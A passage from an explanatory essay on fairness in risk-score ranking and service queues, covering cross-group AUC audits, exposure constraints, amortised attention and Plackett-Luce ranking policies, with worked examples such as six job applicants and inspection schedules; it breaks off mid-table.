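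Kallus and Zhou accept that base rates affect the measure. Calling the gap unfair assumes that defendants who won't reoffend should face the same risk of misranking regardless of race, even if reoffending rates differ by race. Recorded reoffending is more common among Black defendants in these data, so some of the 21-point gap would remain even if the model knew everyone's true risk, though it is hard to tell how much from the AUCs alone. The records are also open to doubt because, like Chicago's citations, they show only what officials noticed.

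Kallus and Zhou worked out what it would take to make the two cross-group values equal. They passed the disadvantaged group's scores through an S-shaped curve, which changes the scores but keeps the order within the group. On the COMPAS data, both values came out at about 0.72, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. But the adjusted scores are no longer good estimates of probability. The method also changes a person's score because of race, which a US public agency could hardly defend in court. Kallus and Zhou present the adjustment to illustrate how much distortion equality would require, and they recommend xAUC for diagnosis.

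### The top of the list

An AUC gives every pair the same weight, wherever the two cases stand. A tax authority that audits one return in 200 has no use for most of those pairs. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows exactly what the AUC averages. For a list of n cases with no ties, let Jₖ be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate when the agency handles the first k cases. Then

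$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1n\,(J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_{n-1}).$$

Capacity for a tenth of the list therefore counts as much as capacity for nine tenths.

Baranovski gives the example of a lender with ten applicants, five of whom would repay, and two models with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.72. The lender can fund only three loans. The top three applicants include two who would repay when ranked by the first model and three when ranked by the second, so choosing the model with the higher AUC would result in one fewer good loan. That model's higher AUC comes from better ranking near the bottom of the list, where the lender makes no decisions.

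Baranovski's remedy is to calculate J at the agency's actual capacity, using the same cut-off for each group. In the twenty-case example with capacity for four, the agency reaches 68% of group A's positives and 12% of its negatives, so J is 0.56 for group A. It reaches nobody from group B, so J is zero for that group. The within-group AUCs did not show this difference, and the cross-group values showed it only faintly.

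The xAUC also doesn't measure the order of positives relative to each other. If the agency in the six-case example swaps days 4 and 5, every positive comes before every negative, and all four values in the table are 1. The agency still reaches group A's positives after 1.5 days on average and group B's after 3.5. If it had capacity for only two cases, it would reach none from group B. Equal cross-group AUCs therefore don't guarantee equal detection times, even when the model makes no errors.

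### Constraints during training

Developers can compare pairs during training instead of adjusting the finished scores. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) did this at Google in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*. They used randomised experiments to measure fairness between pairs of items, and added a penalty for unfair pairs to the training of a large recommendation system. This significantly improved the system's fairness between pairs.

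Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (2019). They arrange the AUCs for every combination of groups in a table like the one for the six cases, then train the model to maximize overall AUC while keeping chosen entries within a small margin of each other. For example, an agency can constrain only the cross-group entries, or the average for each group's positives.

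The fairness constraint lowered the AUC much more on some tasks than on others. One task was to rank toxic Wikipedia comments above harmless ones, and the groups were comments with and without the word "gay". The constraint reduced the cross-group gap from 0.10 to 0.01 and lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.96. Kallus and Zhou's adjustment left a gap of 0.04 but kept the AUC at 0.97. Another task ranked US communities by whether their crime rate was high, using the percentage of Black residents in place of separate groups. The constraint reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.04 but lowered the AUC substantially, from 0.93 to 0.81.

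These constraints still weight every part of the list equally, as do more recent methods. *FairPOT* measures fairness by the xAUC gap, and *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) keeps every within-group and cross-group AUC close to the overall AUC.

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, had already explained why that isn't enough. Their argument uses the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The AUC is the area under this curve, and curves with different shapes can have the same area. In their lending example, good borrowers from either group are equally likely to outrank a bad borrower. But if the bank sets its threshold at 0.85, it rejects 30% of the good borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. Equal areas guarantee only that the curves cross somewhere.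 Here they cross at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also accept about a quarter of the bad borrowers.

Vogel and colleagues therefore constrain the curve at chosen points. Take the threshold that a share α of group A's positives exceed, and call it t(α). The quantity to keep near zero is

$$\Delta(\alpha) = P\bigl(R_1^{B} > t(\alpha)\bigr) - \alpha.$$

If α is one eighth, then one eighth of group B's positives should also score above the threshold. This compares positives with positives, which the xAUC doesn't do. The agency can also choose the points to match its capacity. If Δ is zero at every α, a queue sorted by the score reaches the same share of each group's positives by the end of each day, so detection times are equal.

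On the COMPAS data, Vogel and colleagues first tried a constraint on AUCs. It balanced errors overall, but the model still made slightly more errors against Black non-reoffenders in the top quarter of the scores, where a court might set a threshold for denying bail. They then applied constraints at the points one eighth and one quarter, for both positives and negatives, which aligned the two groups throughout that range with little loss of AUC. On an income-prediction dataset, the same constraints worked almost perfectly but reduced accuracy more.

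### Groups that are harder to predict

A within-group AUC is still worth reporting, because a low one is a sign that few of the group's cases will reach the front. In the depression scores of Petersen and colleagues, AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, and the harder-to-predict groups tended to come later in the order.

To measure the effect on the order, Petersen and colleagues compare each group's share of the selected cases with its share of all positives. They average this ratio over the thresholds τ, counting any value above 1 as 1:

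$$\text{EUR}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\min\left(\frac{P(G \mid \text{selected at } \tau)}{P(G \mid Y=1)},\ 1\right)\right].$$

They call it expected under-representation, which is confusing because a *low* value means the group is under-represented. In the twenty-case example with capacity for four, group B has half the positives and none of the places, so its ratio is zero. The measure averages over the whole list, as the AUC does, so an auditor concerned with a small capacity should average only over the thresholds the agency might use. Petersen and colleagues expect more and better data on the poorly predicted groups will often help more than a new algorithm, though constraints on every prefix of the list can also address unequal uncertainty.

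### Audits in 2026

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, audited PREVENT, an equation that US doctors can use to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke. Their test set had 166,088 patients. The within-group AUCs were similar, at 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for others, which looks like equal treatment.

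With k groups, an auditor has k² within-group and cross-group values to read, so Wang and colleagues proposed one number for each group, the gAUC. It is the share of correctly ordered pairs among those with at least one member in the group. The gAUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for others, a gap that the ordinary AUC did not show.

This simplification loses too much. The gAUC combines a group's positives and negatives, so it can't distinguish favourable errors from unfavourable ones. In the six-case example, it is 5/6 for both A and B, although only B's positives are misplaced. Wang and colleagues also calculated a version that uses the time until the heart attack or stroke, on which Hispanic patients did *better* than others, at 0.841 against 0.775. Asian patients likewise had the lowest gAUC of the three racial groups reported but the highest value on the other version. An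 auditor who used only one of the two measures could easily name the wrong group as disadvantaged, which is a good reason to publish all k² values.

In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) used the xAUC to audit a model that predicted which patients in Ontario would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. Their data covered 1.3 million people aged 65 and over. They chose measures that don't depend on a threshold because hospitals use such scores to decide who gets help first. The model had an AUC of 0.82, and they judged the gaps by sex, rural residence and housing instability acceptable. That is reassuring about the whole list, but a hospital that could help only the top few percent would need to check for gaps among those patients separately.

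Auditors can also change the group a case belongs to and check whether its place in the queue changes. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write 100 invented résumés and variants that differed only in a signal such as sex, age or disability. Scores and shortlists hardly changed, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking and another that gives more weight to the top places produced some borderline warnings. One was for the neutral résumés, so the warnings may be partly noise.

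### How to audit a score used only for ordering

An audit should start with the outcome that the model predicts. Every AUC is calculated against that outcome, so none can reveal that it's the wrong target, such as medical costs used in place of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before use, has the auditor compare the order with a separate measure of need, which can't be the training label or a feature used to derive that label. If no suitable measure exists, the auditor may report the comparison but shouldn't give a verdict on it.

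Next, the auditor needs the agency's capacity, or a plausible range for it. At each capacity level, the audit should report the share of each group's positives that the agency would reach. If these shares differ, the cross-group AUCs can help locate the misplaced cases.

An audit needs to check the order within each group separately. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* that a score can be calibrated for the whole population and still, within one group, rank people who are less likely to be positive above people who are more likely to be, because opposite errors in another group offset the errors in that group. They test whether the share of positives in each group ever falls as the score rises. Where it does, they merge neighbouring scores until it no longer falls, which creates more ties.

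Small groups limit what any audit can find. Petersen and colleagues examined 41 overlapping groups in data on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia. Even after they excluded groups with fewer than 100 people in the test set, the results were too uncertain to show whether the model was fair. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them and reports how large a difference the audit could have detected. Without knowing that size, readers may assume a model is fair when the sample was just too small to reveal a difference.

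Outcomes for the cases at the back of the queue are the hardest data to obtain. To get them, an agency without random audits like those of the IRS would have to set aside some of its capacity for cases chosen at random.

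## Constraining exposure: six job applicants and a queue

An audit can show that one group's positives come too late in the order, but someone still has to draw up a better order. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed a general way to do this. The agency says how it wants good places to be shared between groups, and a program finds the most useful order, or lottery over orders, that shares them that way. Much later work on fair ranking builds on this proposal or argues with it. (This is Ashudeep Singh. A different Singh led the Chicago study.)

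### Six applicants for one job

A recruitment website shows employers six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. An applicant's merit is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The men's merits are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the women's are 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, so sorting by merit puts all the men first.

Employers pay less attention further down the list. Singh and Joachims use a discount that is standard in search research and makes place j worth 1/ln(1 + j):

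| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position value | 1.443 | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The men's places give them an average exposure of 1.025, and the women's give them 0.564. The women therefore get 45% less exposure than the men, although the two groups' average merit differs by only 0.03.

The published example contains some small errors, none of which affect the argument. The paper gives the shortfall as 30%, but its own formula gives 45%. It also prints the merits as 0.80 to 0.75 in one place and 0.81 to 0.76 in another, and neither set reproduces its results. Merits of 0.82 to 0.77 reproduce them to four decimal places, so the published results probably come from those values.

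### Choosing chances instead of orders

Six applicants can stand in 720 different orders, and twenty can stand in more than two quintillion, so a program can't check them one by one. Singh and Joachims get round this by choosing chances. Let P with subscripts i and j be the probability that applicant i gets place j. These probabilities form a square table with a row for each applicant and a column for each place. With merit u and position value v, an applicant's exposure X and the usefulness of the whole policy are

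$$X_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \text{usefulness} = \sum_i u_i X_i.$$

Search researchers call this usefulness discounted cumulative gain, or DCG. The program looks for the table that solves

$$\max_P \sum_i\sum_j u_i P_{ij} v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=1,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,$$

along with whatever fairness constraint the agency adds. Each row sums to 1 because every applicant gets exactly one place, and each column sums to 1 because every place holds one applicant. Without a fairness constraint, the answer is the usual order by merit.

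This is a linear program, which means that the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknown chances. Standard software solves such problems exactly and quickly. Six applicants give 36 unknowns. A fairness constraint can be added if it is also a weighted sum of the chances. Because the program optimizes the whole list at once, it can also find orders such as A, B, B, A, which no method that scores one case at a time can produce.

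The solution may contain fractions, such as a half chance of first place and a half chance of second, which no single order can provide. The website therefore needs a lottery over orders that gives each applicant the right chance of each place. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that one always exists. To find it, the program picks any order that uses only cells of the table with a chance above zero, and gives that order a probability equal to the smallest chance among the cells it uses. It subtracts this probability from those cells and repeats the process until every cell is zero. For six applicants, the lottery never needs more than 26 orders.

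The website then draws one order and shows it. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list.

### Three constraints

Write X with a group's letter for the group's average exposure and U for its average merit. Demographic parity ignores merit and requires

$$X_A = X_B.$$

The next constraint, which the paper calls disparate treatment, makes exposure proportional to merit:

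$$\frac{X_A}{U_A} = \frac{X_B}{U_B}.$$

One reason for it is that people treat some lists as samples. Someone who searches for pictures of chief executives may judge from the results how many chief executives are women.

The last constraint, disparate impact, looks at what exposure brings. An applicant gains from a place only if the employer looks and finds the applicant suitable, which happens at the rate u × X. The constraint makes each group's average gain proportional to its merit:

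$$\frac{1}{U_A}\cdot\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}u_iX_i \;=\; \frac{1}{U_B}\cdot\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}u_iX_i.$$

The last two names come from US discrimination law, but the constraints differ from the legal tests. In law, disparate treatment usually means treating people differently because of their group, and applying any of the three constraints requires knowing who belongs to which group.

The agency has to choose between them on moral grounds. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, insist that fairness always depends on a framework of values. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, borrow four principles from the study of distributive welfare: prior rights, compensation for those who face higher costs, reward for contribution, and fitness, which gives a good to whoever can make the most use of it. Sorting by score follows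 fitness alone. Demographic parity suits a service that everyone has an equal right to, and exposure in proportion to merit is closer to the reward principle.

### What the constraints do to the six applicants

| Policy | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by merit | 1.025 | 0.564 | 3.8193 |
| Demographic parity | 0.795 | 0.795 | 3.8031 |
| Disparate treatment | 0.810 | 0.780 | 3.8044 |
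| Disparate impact | 0.795 | 0.794 | 3.8031 |
| Random order | 0.795 | 0.795 | 3.7903 |

Under merit order, the men's ratio of exposure to merit is 1.7483 times the women's. The disparate treatment constraint brings it to 1.

Choosing between two orders by coin toss satisfies demographic parity. Both orders alternate between men and women, one starting with a man and the other with a woman, and both keep the applicants of each sex in order of merit. Under the disparate treatment constraint, the order that starts with a man comes up 57% of the time.

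Fairness lowers the DCG by at most 0.4%, but even a random order lowers it by only 0.8%, because the six applicants are almost equally good. To show how large the loss can get, Singh and Joachims lower the women's merits to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Demographic parity doesn't depend on merit, so it still leads to the same coin toss. This now lowers the DCG by 21%, because every second person on the list is someone almost no employer wants.

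In that case the disparate treatment constraint has no solution. It would require the men's exposure to be about 40 times the women's, but even putting all the men first makes it only 1.8 times as high. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more items to the list, which widens the range of possible ratios. A search engine can do that, but a health department can't add restaurants to its queue.

They also ran the program on 25 news articles from two sources, with readers' ratings as merit. Sorting by merit kept the smaller source out of the first four places, and the demographic parity constraint moved it up to first or second. The disparate treatment constraint changed almost nothing, because sorting by merit already nearly satisfied it.

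### From exposure to days

In a queue, the value of a place depends on the day it brings. Suppose each further day of waiting does the same harm. Then a place on day t is worth c − bt, where b is the harm of one day's delay and c is a constant. Let W be a case's expected waiting time, and let t with subscript j be the day of place j. The case's exposure is

$$X_i = \sum_j P_{ij}(c - b\,t_j) = c - b\,W_i,$$

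because the chances in a row sum to 1. A group's average exposure is therefore c minus b times its average wait. Two groups have equal exposure exactly when they have equal average waits, so demographic parity of exposure is the test of equal waiting time used in Chicago.

For disparate impact, put the same expression into the group's gain and divide by its merit:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in G}u_i(c-bW_i)}{\sum_{i\in G}u_i} = c - b\,\frac{\sum_{i\in G}u_iW_i}{\sum_{i\in G}u_i} = c - b\,D_G.$$

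The last fraction, D, weights each wait by the chance that the case is positive, so D is the group's detection time. The disparate impact constraint therefore requires equal detection times across groups. By the same algebra, the most useful policy is the one with the shortest overall detection time. The constants b and c drop out of all three results, so the agency doesn't need to know them.

Adding a constant to the value of every place changes what the disparate treatment constraint requires. Take two groups of five cases with average merits of 0.6 and 0.4, and two visits a day for five days. If a place is worth 6 minus its day, exposure proportional to merit means average waits of 2.4 and 3.6 days. If it is worth 11 minus its day, the waits have to be 1.4 and 4.6 days, which is impossible because even the five earliest places average 1.8 days. Each further day lowers a place's value by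 1 on both scales. The scales differ only in whether the last day is worth 1 or 6, and I don't think anyone can say which is right. For a queue, I would drop this constraint and choose between the other two.

The table of chances also shrinks, because all the places on one day are worth the same. The program can use one column per day instead of one per place, and each column then sums to the number of visits that day.

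### Solving the example of groups A and B

Of the ten high cases in the twenty-case example, group A has four at 0.85 and one at 0.60, and group B has five at 0.80. The agency handles two cases a day. Sorting by score gives detection times of 2.0 days for A and 3.8 days for B.

The case at 0.60 is the least likely to be positive, so delaying it costs least, and it takes day 5. Let a be the total of the days on which the four 0.85 cases are handled. All ten days add up to 30, which leaves 25 − a for group B. The detection times are

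$$D_A = \frac{0.85a + 0.60\times5}{4}, \qquad D_B = \frac{0.80\,(25-a)}{4}.$$

They are equal when a is 10.3. Days are whole numbers, so the agency draws lots between a schedule where a is 10 and one where it is 11:

| Day | About 70% of the time | About 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.85), B | A (0.85), B |
| 2 | A (0.85), B | A (0.85), B |
| 3 | A (0.85), B | B, B |
| 4 | A (0.85), B | A (0.85), A (0.85) |
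| 5 | A (0.60), B | A (0.60), B |
| Detection time of A | 2.88 days | 3.09 days |
| Detection time of B | 3.00 days | 2.80 days |

Positives in both groups are detected after 2.94 days on average. The overall average was 2.91 days under sorting, so closing the 1.8-day gap between the groups delays detection by an average of about 40 minutes per positive.

The agency could reasonably skip the lottery and use only the first schedule. That schedule leaves a gap of an eighth of a day in detection time, but it gives both groups an average wait of exactly 3.0 days, so it satisfies demographic parity. Repairing the scores by the method of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues produces the same averages, but the linear program does so without changing the scores.

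The constraint reduces the ranking's utility only slightly here because the groups have the same number of positives and nearly the same scores. It also assigns places by group membership. A US public agency could do this by region or inspector, but hardly by race.

### Fair only on average

A search engine may draw thousands of orders a day, so the exposure each group actually receives soon comes close to the average, but a queue may be drawn only once. In the queue with two identical cases from each group and one visit a day, a coin toss between the orders A, A, B, B and B, B, A, A satisfies every constraint above. Either way, one group waits an average of 1.5 days and the other 3.5.

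The agency has some control over this, because the same table of chances usually allows several lotteries. For the six applicants, the alternating orders leave a gap of 0.23 in average exposure between men and women on any one draw. A coin toss between the order man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same order with men and women swapped gives each applicant the same chances as the alternating orders do, but reduces the gap on each draw to 0.13. The program does not favour the lottery with the smaller gap, so someone has to look for it.

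*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) restricts the lottery to orders that each keep every group's share of the top places within set limits. The method needs only an order within each group, not merit scores, which helps when the scores are suspect. But it means the agency ignores how much better one case is than another.

Other writers favor random selection. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that when there isn't enough of something for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery respects those claims by giving each person a chance. The paper adds that if many institutions use similar models and always pick the top scorers, the same people lose out everywhere and nobody learns how they would have done. Similarly, if an agency never visits the back of its queue, its records won't show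 what it would have found there.

This is a good argument for some lotteries, but it doesn't fit the one the linear program produces. In both schedules for groups A and B, the case scored 0.60 is in the last pair. The program uses chance only to balance the groups' averages, so it gives a low-scoring case no more of a chance than that balance requires. An agency persuaded by Broome's argument would have to add a constraint giving every case a minimum chance, which the program allows.

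### Which constraints survive bad scores

Singh and Joachims assume that the merits are true, but acknowledge that a real system would have to estimate them. How much the assumption matters depends on the constraint.

Suppose group B's cases have a true probability of 0.80, but lenient inspectors have halved their recorded rate, so the model scores them all at 0.40. Sorting by score gives group A an average wait of 1.8 days and group B 4.2. If a place's exposure is 6 minus its day, the disparate treatment constraint requires A to have twice B's exposure, which means average waits of 2 and 4 days. The constraint removes little of the harm, cutting the gap from 2.4 days to 2, because it measures merit by scores that the inspectors' leniency has lowered.

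Equal detection time isn't affected, because a number that multiplies all of a group's merits cancels out of its detection time. The program therefore chooses the same lottery as before, and both groups stay at 2.94 days. The demographic parity constraint ignores merit, though the program still uses the scores to order the cases. The cancellation is a strong reason to prefer equal detection time where one group's outcomes are under-recorded by the same proportion throughout, as they seem to be for Chicago's lenient inspectors. This advantage is lost if the errors differ from case to case within a group.

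In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) asked whether relevance scores, which were developed to put useful search results first, are fit to stand in for what someone deserves. They suspect that fair-ranking work adopted these scores for convenience. They set five criteria for a score used in this way: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In simulations, scores inferred from clicks failed on availability and comparability, because users click only on results shown near the top. Ordinary tax audit records have the same defect, because they cover only the returns selected for audit.

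Even an unbiased estimate is uncertain, and constraints on group averages don't stop a tiny difference in score from deciding which of two cases goes first. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) argues that sorting by expected merit is unfair when merit is uncertain. It proposes drawing a merit value for each candidate at random from the model's probability distribution for that candidate, then sorting by the draws. Two cases estimated at 0.849 and 0.851 would then each go first about half the time if their uncertainty were similar, while a case at 0.20 would rarely overtake either. The method depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate, which is hard to check.

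### What a place is really worth

The values assigned to positions matter as much as merits. An alternative to the alternating schedule gives A's cases days 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 and B's cases days 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5. Both schedules have the same average waits and the same detection times, so a program that values each day equally rates them the same. But if the money runs out, the alternative will have served two cases from A and none from B after the first day, or two from A and four from B after the third. An agency that may have to stop early should value each place in the queue by the chance that the agency will still be open on that day.

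An agency knows which day each place in its queue will be served, but a website has to guess how people look at a list, and the guess can be wrong depending on what else is in the list. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, build on evidence that an item that stands out, such as an article with far more citations than its neighbours, attracts more attention than its place would predict. If the lottery includes such lists, nobody can tell whether the policy is fair. Their method swaps items between the orders in the lottery so that fewer lists contain an outlier. In tests, it achieved this without making the rankings less useful or less fair.

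The same place in a ranking can also be worth more at one time than another. In *Beyond Exposure*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a restaurant, which gains more from appearing in search results at lunchtime, when nearby customers are hungry, than in mid-afternoon. They aim to make income, rather than exposure, proportional to merit over time, where income is exposure multiplied by what each unit of it earns at that moment. Their algorithm came closer to this goal than adapted older methods, although the earnings in the tests were partly simulated. For inspections, the counterpart of income would be the number of meals served before the visit, because a day's delay at a busy canteen exposes more people than a week's delay at a quiet café.

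A related objection is that exposure isn't what people want. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) studies matching platforms that want to keep their users, and finds that fair exposure helps keep them only when each user's prescribed share happens to match what that user needs. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical review, argues more broadly that these methods overlook delayed effects and uncertain outcomes. Both objections apply less to queues where waiting is itself the harm, as in a clinic's waiting room.

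### An objection from one of the inventors

Thorsten Joachims later criticised the approach himself. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) point out that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit, rather than to its square or some other function of it. They also show that proportional exposure can leave someone worse off than a random order would.

Their example has two employers who each look only at the first name on their list, and two applicants, here called X and Y. The table shows the chance that each employer would want each applicant.

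| | Applicant X | Applicant Y |
|---|---|---|
| First employer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second employer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total merit | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The most useful policy with proportional exposure always puts X first for the first employer and puts Y first for the second employer 70% of the time. Y can then expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 interested employers. Y would do better with a coin toss for each list, which would give 0.35, or with X's places, which would give 0.42.

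Saito and Joachims propose maximising the product of the applicants' gains, known as Nash welfare, instead of the sum. This rule puts X first for the first employer and Y first for the second, so X gets 0.8 and Y gets 0.4. Both do better than under a coin toss, and the total falls only from 1.23 to 1.20. In simulations where a few items were very popular, proportional exposure left 40% of items at least 10% worse off than a random order did, while the product rule left almost none that much worse off.

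The objection is convincing for a market with many employers but much weaker for a single queue, where any given place is worth the same to every case. One case can therefore do better than in a random order only if another does worse. Each case's merit is a fixed factor in the product, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the rule gives every case the same expected exposure, as drawing lots would. Saito and Joachims also offer an adjustable version that gives more weight to cases with higher merit. In a single queue, a setting of 1 makes each case's exposure proportional to its merit whenever the places allow, which is the rule they set out to replace. Their method would be more useful to a clinic whose patients prefer different times of day, because a slot that one patient dislikes may suit another.

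### Unfairness within a group

All three constraints compare group averages, so they allow large differences within a group. In the coin toss for the six applicants, the first man has an exposure of 1.18 and the third has 0.54, although their merits are 0.82 and 0.80. The example began with the same complaint, that a small difference in merit led to a large difference in exposure, but here it applies to two men. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem.

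They suggest adding constraints for more characteristics, such as race or disability, and in the extreme treating each person as a separate group. For disparate treatment, this makes everyone's exposure proportional to their own merit. The approach fails for disparate impact. A single person's gain is u × X, and dividing by u leaves X, so the constraint requires equal exposure for everyone. In a queue, requiring equal detection time for every individual would give everyone the same expected wait, which would make the scores useless.

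The published measures can also fail to detect bad ordering within a group. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) tested eleven measures against thirteen properties that a good measure might have, and most had only a few. The disparate treatment ratio does not change when two members of the same group swap places, so a website could put the least suitable woman ahead of the most suitable one without affecting its fairness score.

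They also found that the values depend on the length of the list. If one of two equal-sized groups is ranked entirely ahead of the other, the ratio of their exposures is 1.82 for six applicants but only about 1.60 for a hundred. An auditor who compared the two ratios would think the longer list was fairer, though both lists are as unequal as possible. Average waits in days are easier to interpret, which is another reason to convert exposure into time.

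### Keeping accounts over many rankings

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, independently proposed a way to be fair to individuals without a lottery. Their system keeps an account for each person of the attention received so far and the attention deserved so far. Each new ranking then moves up the people with the largest deficits. Let a be the attention that person i receives in ranking l, and r the person's merit, with both scaled to sum to 1 in each ranking. The system tries to keep

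$$\sum_i\left|\sum_{l}a_i^{l}-\sum_{l}r_i^{l}\right|$$

small, and the usefulness of each ranking must not fall below a set fraction of the best possible. The authors call this amortised fairness, because it spreads the debt over time. Their program assigns each person to exactly one place, so it produces one definite order every time.

Accounts have an advantage over a lottery because they keep track of earlier rounds. If a coin toss chooses between A, A, B, B and B, B, A, A each round, the same group goes first in both of the first two rounds half the time. With accounts, the groups take turns going first and have had equal exposure after every second round.

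Biega and colleagues tested the method on 100 people of equal merit, where only the person ranked first got attention. The measured unfairness returned to zero every 100 rankings, once everyone had been first, but grew without limit under a fixed order. They got similar results with thousands of Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as merit. The ratings were so close together that the system could often rotate listings with little loss of usefulness. When merit fell steeply from one person to the next, requiring the ranking to keep even half of its usefulness ruled out any change to the order. As in the example of the six applicants, the method works best where differences in merit are small.

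It also takes time, and exposure took longer to balance on a question-and-answer site where each author appeared in few rankings. A patient with one appointment or a defendant with one hearing may never appear again, in which case any shortfall in that person's exposure is never corrected. The agency could track exposure by group instead, but then the correction would go to a later patient rather than the one who missed out.

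Where scores are suspect, Biega and colleagues recommend giving everyone equal attention regardless of merit. Measuring differences also avoids a problem with ratios, which *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) notes are undefined for anyone with zero merit. However, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that one version of the amortised measure gives the last visible place a value of zero, the same as a place nobody sees. If the list shows ten places, a deserving item in tenth place counts as ignored, which makes the list look less fair than it is.

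A total over everyone can also hide one person's large deficit. In *What's in a Query* (2025), Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, including Biega, therefore reduce the largest gap between attention and merit for any individual. On data covering about 6,200 people, their method cut this gap by 70%, compared with 28% for the 2018 method and 3% for proportional exposure by linear program. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which was built for this measure and did worse than the 2018 method on the older one. The linear program also had to leave the original order unchanged whenever its constraint had no solution.

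Another problem, raised by Balagopalan and colleagues, is that attention can be unwelcome, as when a doctor comes first in a search for the worst doctor in town. Earlier accounts treat all attention as welcome, so the usual measures would count two people's equal totals as fair even if one of them received attention mainly from such searches. Balagopalan and colleagues instead multiply each ranking's attention by a positive or negative weight before adding it up. A public agency that uses one risk score both to offer help and to choose whom to investigate would need the same correction. Otherwise, it could treat a family's place at the front of the investigation queue as equivalent to a place at the front of the queue for help.

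## Training on the order itself: ranking policies and court dates

The linear program and the attention accounts both start from existing scores. Developers first fit a model to past labels, one case at a time, and the agency then looks for a fair order. Researchers call this predict-then-optimise, or two-stage training. In end-to-end training, developers instead turn the scores into an order at every training step, measure how good that order is, and adjust the model to improve it.

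### A closer fit and a worse order

Suppose two models estimate the probabilities for three cases, K, L and M.

| | K | L | M | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | – |
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.0032 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0400 |

Model 1 has less than a tenth of Model 2's squared error, but it puts M ahead of L. Model 2's score for K is far off, but this doesn't change the order, because K comes first at any score above 0.50. An agency with room for two cases would do better with Model 2. Ordinary training would still select Model 1, because it penalises errors by their size, whether or not they change the order.

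A flexible model with plenty of data can get all three cases right. In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) cite theoretical results showing that two-stage training leads to better decisions when the model can represent the true relationship and has enough data to learn it, while end-to-end training leads to better decisions when the model is too simple. A regression that just adds up sixteen features, like Chicago's, may well be too simple.

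Wang and Chen also describe how a fair rule can produce an unfair result when it relies on biased predictions. To illustrate their example with invented numbers, suppose an agency has 12 hours of help to share between groups A and B, and an hour of help benefits both equally. The model underestimates the benefit to group B by half. If the agency equalises the *predicted* benefit, it gives group A 4 hours and group B 8, so group B gets twice the true benefit that group A gets.

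### A lottery with adjustable odds

Developers usually train a model by changing its parameters slightly, checking whether the result improves, and continuing in that direction if it does. This fails for a sorted list because a small change in the scores usually leaves the order unchanged.

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, avoid the problem by training a lottery over orders, whose odds change smoothly with the scores. They use the Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each case with score h gets a weight of e to the power h. The lottery draws the first case with probability proportional to its weight, removes it, and draws the next from those that remain. These scores can be any number and aren't probabilities. If the order r puts case r₁ first, r₂ next and so on, its probability is

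$$P(r) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{h(r_k)}}{e^{h(r_k)}+\dots+e^{h(r_n)}}.$$

Let K, L and M have scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, which give weights of about 3, 2 and 1. K comes first with probability 3/6. L then comes second with probability 2/3, so the order K, L, M has probability 1/3.

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
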